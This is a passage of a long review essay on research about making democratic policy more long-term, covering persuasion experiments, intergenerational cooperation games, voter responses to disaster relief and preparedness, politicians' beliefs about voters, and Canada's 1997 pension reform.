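Young people will live to see more of the future, so some writers have proposed lowering the voting age, reserving seats in parliament for the young or giving their votes extra weight. John reviewed the evidence in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* and concluded that such reforms would probably do little to make policy more long-term.

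If younger people were more patient, discount rates should rise with age. John cites five studies in which they rose, six in which they fell and three that found no relationship. Many of these studies involved personal rewards delayed by less than a year, so they provide little evidence about how people judge public policies over decades.

The pension experiment is more relevant because its reform would take 40 years to pay off. Respondents over about 40 could expect to die before then, so they had no selfish reason to support it. Yet Jacobs and Matthews found no discernible effect of age on willingness to accept the delay. Christensen and Rapeli also found no evidence that younger people minded delay less.

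The strongest opposing evidence comes from real votes. The economist Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 Swiss referendums and found that younger and older voters tended to support whatever benefited their own age group. John points out that most of the referendums concerned issues such as school spending and retirement, where people may vote for what they need now rather than what they will need later. On environmental questions, a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the greener option.

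That difference is too small for a change in voting power to have much effect. If it is ten percentage points and builds up evenly over the 60 years between the two ages, a reform that made the average voter ten years younger would add less than two points to the green vote. This could decide a close referendum, but making the electorate that much younger would be very hard, given how unpopular a lower voting age was in Fairbrother's survey. John would prefer an advisory assembly of young people whose pensions depended on how well their advice turned out 30 years later. Its members would then have a reason to think ahead even if they were no more patient than anyone else.

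## Experiments on persuasion, group voting and deliberation

If changing the age of the electorate would do little for long-term policy, advocates can instead try to change what voters think or how they make decisions together. Messages and writing exercises have mostly produced small increases in support. In one laboratory game, a binding vote had a much larger effect, mainly because it gave control to people who already cared about those who came after them.

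### The broken bottle

The psychologists who surveyed Americans about 20 measures for future generations also tried to raise support for such measures. They began with a thought experiment from *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path that a child was about to walk down, and said whether they would pick up the pieces. They then read that it shouldn't matter whether the child will cut herself in a week, a decade or a century. A short text applied the same principle to future generations, and participants spent two or three minutes writing about how they could help those generations.

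The psychologists then asked about ten moderately popular measures, which left room for support to rise. They reported the results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which shows how much individual answers vary. At a d of 0.2, a random person who did the exercise has about a 56% chance of scoring higher than a random person who did not.

Among 975 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, the exercise raised concern for future generations and support for the measures by 0.21 each. In a national sample of 1,004, concern rose by 0.32, but support rose by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The effect on support became significant after the psychologists adjusted for age, class, religiosity and politics. When they combined the two samples, which they had not planned to do, the effect on support was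 0.13.

The exercise probably has a small effect on support, but the rise in concern is a poor measure of that effect. The concern scale measures whether participants think people have a duty to protect future generations, and they had just read that people do. Some may have repeated what they had read without changing their view of any policy.

*The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) had already compared the broken-glass exercise with three others, using 2,135 people. One group wrote a letter from the year 2500 to the present, another listed problems that might get worse by 2500 and suggested solutions, and a third wrote a speech as the head of a new committee for future generations. All four exercises increased people's sense of responsibility to distant generations, by between 0.30 and 0.63, and the broken-glass exercise had the largest effect.

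Participants could also give part of a possible $10 bonus to a tree-planting charity. Only the broken-glass exercise increased donations (d = 0.14). That result could easily be luck, because even if none of the four exercises had any effect, four independent tests would have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result.

### Telling people what others think

Another approach is to tell people how popular the measures already are, since most Americans guess far too low. The psychologists recruited 796 people online and showed about half of them bar charts of actual support for ten measures whose popularity people had badly underestimated.

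The charts raised these participants' average guess from 52% to 76%. Their own support averaged 5.03 on the six-point scale, compared with 4.71 among people who saw no charts. This difference (d = 0.37) was well above the effect of the broken glass on support.

Both averages are well above 4 ("somewhat support"), so the charts may have made existing supporters more enthusiastic and converted few opponents. Some participants may also have raised their ratings because they could see what the researchers expected. Enthusiasm still matters if supporters have been keeping quiet because they thought they were in a minority, but the experiment did not test whether people who saw the charts were more likely to speak up or contact a legislator.

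### Letters to the future

The 35-country research on responsibility to future generations ended with an experiment on persuasion. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) compared five exercises with a control task, writing about one's daily routine. The 3,175 participants then rated their support for environmental policies from 1 to 6 and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to the tree-planting charity. The control group's averages were 4.49 for support and $3.31 for donations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the control group.

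| Exercise | What participants did | Policy support | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Told someone born in 2022 what they could do now to give that person a sustainable future in 2050 | +0.19* | +$0.49* |
| Longtermism | Read 385 words from *What We Owe the Future* | +0.15* | +$0.14 |
| Legacy | Wrote about what they wanted to leave behind | +0.11 | +$0.26 |
| Video | Watched a one-minute film about preserving the Grand Canyon | +0.10 | +$0.23 |
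| Past sacrifice | Wrote about what earlier generations gave up and how they themselves had benefited | +0.03 | +$0.16 |

All five exercises made people feel more responsible for future generations and more willing to change their own behaviour. Only the letter raised both policy support and donations. But the researchers compared each exercise only with the control group, so the results don't show that the letter works better than the book excerpt, which raised policy support by nearly as much.

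The letter also had an advantage because it asked people to write about sustainability just before they answered questions about the environment, while the past-sacrifice exercise didn't mention the environment. The letter group also ended up smaller, with 478 people compared with between 514 and 555 in the others. If some people gave up because they disliked the task, those who remained may have been more sympathetic from the start, although the groups did not differ in their demographics.

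Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) have since tested the letter on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared 11 methods among 59,440 people in 63 countries. In this version, people wrote to a child they were close to, who would read the letter as an adult. Writing it raised support for climate policies, including carbon taxes, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, the largest effect of any method on policy support. Support rose at nearly every level of belief in climate change, from sceptics to firm believers, while most of the other methods had little effect on sceptics.

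The letter did worse when people had to make an effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-finding task, and each page paid for a real tree. None of the 11 methods increased the number of trees, and several, including the letter, reduced it. Those methods also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience with the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five methods seemed to increase tree planting, but the letter did not. About half the participants completed all eight pages, which left little room for improvement.

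The tournament also tested correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. Unlike the bar charts in the American experiment, this had no effect on policy support. The results may differ because most people already have views about climate change, whereas few have thought about, say, a committee to audit spending on future generations. People with no firm opinion have more reason to go along with the majority. If so, publicising the true level of support would help most before a measure becomes controversial.

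Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 methods on 7,624 American adults. Writing to a child made people more likely to say they would act on climate change and share information about it, and more likely to believe that such actions help. These were the study's main outcomes, which did not include support for policies. Statistics about other people's climate views did not increase intentions to act or to share information.

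Receiving a letter seems to be less effective than writing one. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter in the voice of an unnamed person in the future or the parent's own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. People may be more persuaded by arguments they have to put into words themselves. The letters may also have had no detectable effect because the factual report itself persuaded some parents, which an essay about someone's morning routine is unlikely to do. The difference matters to campaigners because it is easier to send letters to a million households than to get a million people to write them.

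### Counting descendants

Most of these experiments didn't tell participants what the policies would cost them. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked 1,615 Swedish adults about four climate policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothes more expensive, and told each person what they would pay, based on their own spending.

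Before seeing the policies, about half the participants said how many children they had or planned to have and read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years. If someone has two children and every descendant does the same, the eighth generation alone will have 256 members. These participants then divided an imaginary sum between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500. The others did both tasks after answering the policy questions.

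Doing the tasks first raised average support by about 0.4 on a 10-point scale, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. The increase was significant for every policy except the one on flights. The effect is small but more useful to campaigners than a similar increase in support for a policy with no price.

The experiment cannot show whether the number of descendants caused the increase, because the same people also divided the money, and either task alone might have caused it. Participants who did both tasks first were also more worried about the climate effects of what they and other Swedes bought, which may be why they were more willing to accept the policies. An exploratory analysis found the effect only among women and non-binary people. This result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a campaign around it.

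Participants also discounted the future when they divided the money, giving the most to people alive today and less to those at each later date. The best-fitting curve included an extra drop for everyone after the present generation, on top of a gradual decline with time. Barnfield found a steadier decline in the British experiment, but the Swedish curve fitted only slightly better than one with a constant discount rate, so the two results may not conflict.

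### Present danger or distant generations

Advocates disagree about whether to mention distant generations. Campaigners could talk only about the danger to voters and their children, and so avoid having to defend a philosophical view many people have never heard of.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Long termism vs existential risk* doubted that appealing to existential risk would be more persuasive than appealing to longtermism. In message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the educated public responded about equally well to both. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk" as names for the danger.

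In three pilot studies, people liked longtermism less than other ideas from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This was true whether they saw the word, a description of the idea, or both. Reducing global catastrophic risk was relatively popular, even though much of the harm from such a catastrophe might fall on later generations. People may therefore object less to protecting the future than to giving it priority.

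*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests of messages about AI with 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly technology can advance, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives.

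This is evidence against leading with extinction, but it is weaker evidence about appeals to future generations. The messages described different harms as well as different victims, and many people who warn of extinction from AI expect it within the lifetimes of people now alive. The most popular message may also win support for the wrong policy. Someone worried about losing their job to AI might want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would prevent a catastrophe. The kind of coalition Stix and Maas propose would need messages that build support for measures both camps want.

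To compare danger to oneself with danger to others more closely, Sinclair and colleagues had some participants imagine themselves living through a future damaged by climate change, while others imagined a fictional character in the same position. Imagining themselves increased people's intentions to act more than any other method did, but writing to a child they loved came a close second.

A child one knows is still very different from a stranger in the year 2500. A better test would give every participant the same policy, cost and number of lives saved, and vary only when the people saved would live. Barnfield's experiment came close to this, and participants somewhat preferred policies that brought benefits within their lifetime. This is a reason to mention present benefits where a policy has them, but it doesn't show that also mentioning later generations would reduce support.

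### An audience that already agreed

The people who come to a talk are rarely typical, though campaigners often judge a talk by how its audience responds. In March 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of AI more capable than humans. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

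Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate and 6 lowering it. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

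The event had much less room to change what people wanted done, because 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, a change of two or three people in a group of 89. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Only about six of the 89 had not agreed before the event, so a campaigner can't use the results to predict how the talk would affect sceptics.

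About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second survey, the measured increase is too large. Kestin and Soares also note that people may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The survey also had no questions about particular laws. Someone can believe AI is very dangerous and still oppose a proposal to restrict it, for instance because they doubt other countries would comply.

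### Whether the effects would last

In the experiments with the broken glass, the letters and the bar charts, researchers measured support in the same session as the exercise. A policy that takes years to pass needs support that lasts much longer. The psychologists who tested the bar charts acknowledge that correcting people's beliefs about others may have only limited or short-lived effects. Gazmararian found changes among new parents that lasted at least two years, but having a child is a lasting change in someone's life, unlike a writing exercise that takes a few minutes.

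Participants in these experiments also heard only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would talk about the cost, and support in the British survey on climate deaths fell steeply as the cost rose. Opponents who got voters thinking about their tax bills could plausibly cancel out a gain as small as the one from the letter.

Opponents could easily rebut the bar charts, which showed support for measures without stating their cost, by publishing a poll that stated the cost. Voters would then see two conflicting figures and might trust neither. Kestin's questions at Harvard were the closest thing to opposition in any of this research, but he was hosting a discussion rather than trying to defeat a law.

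A small, brief effect could still matter at the right time, such as just before a close referendum. But the evidence gives little reason to think messages alone would sustain support for a costly policy.

### A vote that binds everyone

A group may protect the future better by changing how it makes decisions, even if few of its members change their minds. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this with a game in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If together they take 50 or fewer, the pool refills and passes to another five players. If they take more, the pool does not refill and every later group gets nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance that another group will follow, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

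Players gain nothing from leaving units behind, and later groups cannot repay them, so a purely selfish player would take 20. Most players (68%) took their fair share of 10 or less, but that was not enough to protect the pool. Of 20 games, 18 continued to a second group, and the first group left a full pool in only four of those. Two pools survived to the third group and none to the fourth.

In a second version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount, the one in the middle when the votes are in order. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

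A simple calculation shows why the vote helped so much. Suppose that each player has a 68% chance of being a cooperator, who takes exactly 10, and a 32% chance of being a defector, who takes 20. Without a vote, one defector is enough to exhaust the pool, so a group succeeds only if all five cooperate:

0.68^5 ≈ 15%

With a vote, three cooperators can set the amount for everyone. The chance that a random group contains at least three is about 81%.

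Voting also led more players to show restraint. About 88% voted to take 10 units or less, while 68% took that little when acting alone. Hauser and colleagues think this is because some people will make a sacrifice only if others do too. When the result applies to everyone, nobody risks giving up 10 units only to see another player exhaust the pool. With 88% of players cooperating, the chance of a majority for restraint rises to nearly 99%.

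Even a small chance of failure adds up, because every generation has to make the same choice again. The researchers used the players' actual decisions to simulate 15 generations, and about 84% of pools survived under the vote. Long-term laws have the same problem when each new government can repeal them, although governments rarely face a choice as clear as whether to leave 50 units in the pool.

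The researchers also made restraint harder. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive. Reducing the chance that there would be a next group had a smaller effect. In every case, voting groups still did much better than the original groups without a vote.

Voting worked far less well in another version, which bound three players to the median of their own votes and let the other two take whatever they liked. If the three bound players and one of the others took 10 each, the last player could exhaust the pool by taking 20, for a total of 60. In the simulation, only 1.5% of these pools survived for 15 generations. Hauser and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which did not bind every major polluter. The comparison is reasonable, but the players could not refuse the vote as countries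 can refuse to join a treaty, and getting everyone to accept a binding rule is often the hardest part of long-term policy.

The result also depends on most people already wanting to leave something for the next group. If 68% had wanted to take everything, voting would have exhausted most pools. Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries also have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, education and corruption, but such countries may differ in other ways. In the game, everyone knew exactly how much was safe to take, and the vote gave everyone the same amount. Real voters must usually judge policies with uncertain effects that burden some people more than others.

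Groups can also restrain their members through punishment, without a vote. In the game studied by Lohse and Waichman (2020) in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, players had to contribute enough between them to provide a benefit that only later groups would enjoy. Groups rarely managed this without punishment. They did better when players could punish others in their own generation, though not always well enough to sustain cooperation.

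Players also cooperate more when they might benefit themselves. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave some players a 50% chance of being in the next group. This generally led them to leave more, but the effect disappeared when they heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers' explanation, which is speculative, is that the noise made the group seem larger, so players felt less likely to benefit. The result shows that a personal stake in the future may not be a reliable motive, even in a simple game.

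### Speaking for people who are not there

In Future Design, a method developed in Japan by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues, some participants represent future people. They imagine that they live several decades from now and argue for what they would want the present generation to do. The other participants speak for themselves, and the two groups try to agree.

Researchers have tested the idea with a game called the intergenerational sustainability dilemma. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes a version for individual players. The first player can take 3,600 points or 2,700. Taking 3,600 reduces the next player's options to 2,700 and 1,800, so the first player gains 900 points and the next loses 900. If every player takes the larger sum, it shrinks by 900 points each time.

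In the version used to test Future Design, small groups discussed the choice before making it. They chose the sustainable option 28% of the time in ordinary discussions and 60% of the time when one member was assigned to represent later groups, even though that member had no veto. But the researchers had told the representative which side to take, and the others may have found it awkward to refuse someone sitting in front of them. A minister can more easily ignore a report from a distant advisory body.

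Residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, have used the method to discuss plans for 2060. Playing the role of someone alive in 2060 may help people notice needs they would otherwise overlook, such as replacing old water pipes, but it cannot reveal what people will want then. Participants may attribute their present opinions to an imaginary descendant, and two people with opposing politics could each sincerely claim to speak for the future.

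Researchers in Finland have also used citizens' panels, including one in the region of Satakunta, to study whether discussion helps people think about later generations. Residents on these panels learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups. The panels are closer to real politics than a game with points, but they have the same problem as the Harvard audience, because people who volunteer to discuss the distant future may care about it more than their neighbours do. Comparing members' views before and after a panel would not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the information they received. To separate the two, researchers would need to randomly assign some volunteers to read the same material without discussing it.

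Even if deliberation changed every panel member's mind, the panel would still have to persuade a public that hadn't heard the discussion. Voters might trust the conclusions of people like themselves more than those of politicians. But unelected officials did little to reassure people in Jacobs and Matthews' experiments, and a panel of strangers might do no better.

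## How voters and politicians have treated long-term spending

Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Voters may have encouraged this imbalance. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. The study didn't ask voters why they voted as they did, so the result is hard to interpret.

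### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra studied county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in every state except Alaska. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for national swings, so their result can't be explained simply by some counties always flooding or always voting Republican.

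When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, voters may have rewarded preparedness spending slightly, but no more than about 15% as much as they rewarded the same increase in relief.

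Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. The projects would also prevent damage later, though they would gradually wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which makes the total benefit of a dollar

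7.37 / (1.04^4 × 1.06^4 − 1) ≈ $15

This figure's standard error implies a range from about $3 to $28, and new projects might achieve less than past ones if officials chose the most urgent ones first. But even $3 would be a good return.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in an unusual sense, since spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending earlier in the term. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term, so slow results can't fully explain why preparedness went unrewarded. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness that reached them personally.

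Preparedness spending was also tiny. Excluding grants to fire departments, it never exceeded $1.59 per person over the three years before an election, and many voters probably never heard about it. A programme called Project Impact got more local attention. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with the programme than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

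### Wanting prevention without rewarding it

Other researchers have confirmed that relief wins votes, and there is also evidence that prevention does not. *Voter Gratitude Persists* found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised its vote share by 7 percentage points in affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005 and none in 2009. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. They found that voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans, even though the plans reduced the harm that disasters did to municipal budgets.

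The main challenge to these results is over whether they show what voters want. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19, gave similar results, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen somewhat.

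Gilens and colleagues also asked people to rate imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention increased the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while spending more on relief increased it by only 1.5 points.

But these respondents knew exactly what each governor had done. Real voters seldom hear about a stronger flood wall, whereas relief arrives just after a disaster has been in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information may explain why Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness. If so, people can want prevention and still not credit politicians for it.

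Referendums avoid part of this problem because the measure is printed on the ballot. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that American state legislatures put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures of that type. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Several of the measures also relied on borrowing, which leaves much of the cost to later taxpayers.

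Recent disasters can also increase support for long-term spending. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the projects would not directly protect. But the attention may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later poll counted only first choices, so the real decline was probably smaller.

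In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the three researchers, advises officials to feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. The surveys suggest that voters are unlikely to punish them for it, but the French mayors' experience gives them reason not to expect a reward.

Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. People chose between two imaginary parliamentary candidates with different disaster records. They gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparation, but when they read that preparation had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. People who repeatedly read about successful preparation also became more willing to reward later attempts.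 Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption caused their doubts. Similarly, in Jacobs and Matthews' pension experiment, doubts about whether the benefits would arrive seemed to matter more than impatience.

Politicians may do better when a policy visibly helps individual households. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) reports that Mexico City neighbourhoods that received a programme to help households cope with water shortages voted more for the governing party than similar neighbourhoods that did not. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports no overall gain for incumbents after California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. Incumbents gained modestly where insurance problems had been rare, but not where they were chronic, possibly because voters there thought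 a temporary ban was inadequate.

### How local politicians choose

Politicians act on what they think voters want, but may misjudge it. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The politicians imagined that a busy bridge in their municipality was in very poor condition. They could repair it quickly and get another 10 years of use, or spend five years building a new bridge that would last at least 60. In 2021 and 2022, the question emphasized much more strongly the long detours, congestion and public frustration that building the new bridge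 would cause.

In every year, most politicians chose the new bridge, but the share fell by about 12 percentage points when the question stressed the disruption. The drop was similar among the 629 politicians who answered both versions. However, the researchers also made the repair more attractive by shortening it from four months to ten weeks and saying that it would hardly affect traffic. The result therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the greater disruption of building the new bridge.

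Choosing the repair was not necessarily short-sighted either. If the municipality could repeat the ten-week repair every decade, 60 years of use would take about 60 weeks of work, compared with five years of detours. The question also left out money, which is often the main sacrifice a long-term policy requires.

Many theories of democracy predict that politicians will avoid long-term projects as an election approaches. Sheffer and colleagues could test this because Canadian provinces hold municipal elections at different times. They found no such effect, even when they compared the same politicians at different times before an election. Most Canadian local politicians who run again win, so they may feel little pressure. They may also think that voters will forgive roadworks for the sake of a new bridge. Since the researchers measured the time to an election in years, they could have missed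 a change in the last few weeks of a campaign.

Politicians' beliefs about voters were more strongly correlated with their choices. In 2022, 48% of the politicians said that voters focus on the short term, 35% said the long term, and the rest were in between. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters looked ahead. These beliefs may not have caused the choices, since a politician who likes long-term projects may simply assume that voters do too.

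Sheffer and colleagues also argue that politicians who think voters look ahead are less sensitive to short-term costs, but the evidence for this is weak. Support for the new bridge fell by 13 points among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted and by 8 points among those who thought voters looked ahead, and the margins of error are too large to show that the two drops differ.

Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, invited nearly every local councillor in Sweden to take part in a survey, and 3,925 did. Most thought that electoral competition encourages public investment, though only a small minority of those in governing coalitions seemed prepared to change policy just to improve their chances in a close election. Budget records fit the majority's view, since municipalities invested more in years when they faced closer competition.

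One reason may be that voters can see a new park or bridge as soon as work begins, and the construction creates local jobs. Swedish municipalities are also allowed to borrow for investments but not for running costs, so investment is one of the easier ways to spend money before an election. These reasons would not apply to a vaccine stockpile or a pension reserve. Cronert and Nyman chose Sweden as a place where short-termism was likely to be weak, so politicians elsewhere may think differently.

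Councillors were more supportive of investments funded from a budget surplus than of those that would require higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. The cost is the same in principle, because a surplus could pay for something else, but people usually mind losing something they have more than missing out on a gain of the same size. Municipalities also invested more in years after a surplus, so campaigners may have a better chance of starting a long-term programme when there is money to spare.

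### When governments invest for the long term

*The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of what helps or hinders policy investments. The table summarises the main findings on governments.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No election soon | Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years | Mixed: members of the US House vote for more environmental bills before elections |
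| A safe hold on office | Petrol taxes are higher where electoral competition is weaker | Mixed: Swedish municipalities invest more when competition is close |
| Low risk of reversal | Swedish councillors who expect policies to last see less conflict between investing and winning votes | Based on what politicians say |
| Sharing power with other parties | Parties in power-sharing systems give investment more space in their manifestos | Manifestos are promises, not spending |
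| Regular talks with employers and unions | Rich democracies with such talks invest more in climate policy, education and research | Correlations between countries |
| No austerity | Governments cut the share of spending that goes to infrastructure and research when they reduce deficits | Mixed: education and childcare often escape the cuts |

Two Swedish findings on electoral safety seem to conflict but could both be true. In a second study by Cronert and colleagues, councillors who felt safer were less likely to see a conflict between long-term investment and winning votes. Yet Cronert and Nyman found more investment when competition was close. A safe politician can risk an investment that voters dislike, while a politician in danger of losing may choose an investment that voters like.

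Electoral incentives differ by type of investment. In *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, Jacques compared party manifestos in rich democracies with each party's chances of entering government. Parties with better chances gave more space to technology and infrastructure, which offer few quick benefits. Parties gave the most space to education when competition was closest, probably because parents, students and teachers notice the benefits soon. What parties wrote about the environment depended more on whether they were left-wing or right-wing.

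Power-sharing can reduce the risk of reversal, because a party that expects to join the next coalition or keep a veto can stop later governments from dismantling what it paid for. In Jacques' analysis, a party's chances of entering government made no difference to its investment promises in countries where other institutions strongly constrained the government. This suggests that electoral safety and power-sharing can partly substitute for each other in reassuring a party that its investment will last.

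Talks with employers and unions also let people who would lose from a reform bargain for compensation before it passes, the kind of side payment that bargaining theory recommends. Finnegan found that rich democracies with regular talks between the state and interest groups invested more in climate policy, and Seidl found a similar pattern for education, research and job training. Neither correlation separates the effect of compensation from the effect of the talks themselves. Employers and unions might support a reform because they received compensation, or because they helped write it and trusted the result.

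### How Canada reformed its pension plan

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs compared pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States and concluded that governments need to be fairly secure in office to make long-term investments.

In the mid-1990s, workers and employers together paid a little under 6% of covered earnings into the Canada Pension Plan, which spent most of the money on current pensions. Official forecasts suggested that the plan's reserve would run out by 2015 and that contributions would have to reach 14.2% by 2030. In 1997, the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions to 9.9% by 2003 and invest the surplus.

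For a worker with $30,000 in covered earnings, total contributions would rise from about $1,800 a year to $2,970, with the employer paying half. Without the reform, contributions on the same earnings would eventually have reached $4,260. Workers and employers at the time therefore paid more to keep later contributions lower. The reform also slightly reduced new benefits and tightened the rules for disability pensions, which left some future claimants worse off. People already receiving pensions kept them in full, which removed a strong reason for them to oppose the change.

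The federal government cannot make major changes to the plan without the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, representing at least two-thirds of the population. Eight of the ten provinces agreed to the reform, while British Columbia and Saskatchewan refused. Ontario had more than a third of the population, so it could have blocked the reform on its own.

The federal Liberals were in a fairly strong position because two rival parties divided the conservative vote, which fits Jacobs's view that electoral safety helps. But a nearby election did not stop them from making the agreement, less than four months before the general election. They also had good reason to act, since waiting would have made the eventual increase larger.

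The agreement held partly because it was hard to undo. A later federal government would again have needed the provinces' consent to change the contribution rate or take over the fund. A separate investment board managed the money independently of the government, so ministers could not easily spend it on something else. The contribution rate reached 9.9% on schedule and stayed there until 2019, when it began to rise to pay for larger pensions.

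Distrustful voters may also have found the separate fund reassuring, as Americans did in Jacobs and Matthews' experiments on the petrol tax. But the increase took only six years, and many of the workers who paid it expected to draw a pension themselves. A policy that benefits only people not yet born would have fewer defenders.

### Why copying an institution may not work

The correlations in Ogami's review do not show that a country would invest more if it copied Canada's investment board or Sweden's talks with unions. Countries where political opponents already trust each other may be more likely both to share power and to pay for long-term policies. In that case, trust would explain the correlation, and a new committee would not create that trust. Causation could also run the other way, if governments first decide to invest and then invite employers and unions to help.

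Institutions also tend to occur together. Many countries with regular talks between the state, employers and unions also have proportional voting and coalition governments. With only a few dozen rich democracies to compare, researchers can't reliably tell which of these features matters. Swedish municipalities avoid some of this difficulty because they all operate under the same national rules, but comparing them therefore can't show what would happen if those rules changed.

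An institution that helps in one country may fail in another. Jacques' result implies that making politicians safer would do little where power-sharing already protects investments. Similarly, union leaders who represent most workers can agree to a pension reform and persuade their members to accept it, but if they represent only one worker in ten, the other nine may still oppose it.

Rules that make policies hard to change can protect bad policies as well as good ones. Canada's provinces can stop a federal government from diverting money from the pension fund, but they could also have blocked the reform that built the fund up. If British Columbia and Saskatchewan had persuaded Ontario to join them in opposing the reform, contributions would have stayed too low.

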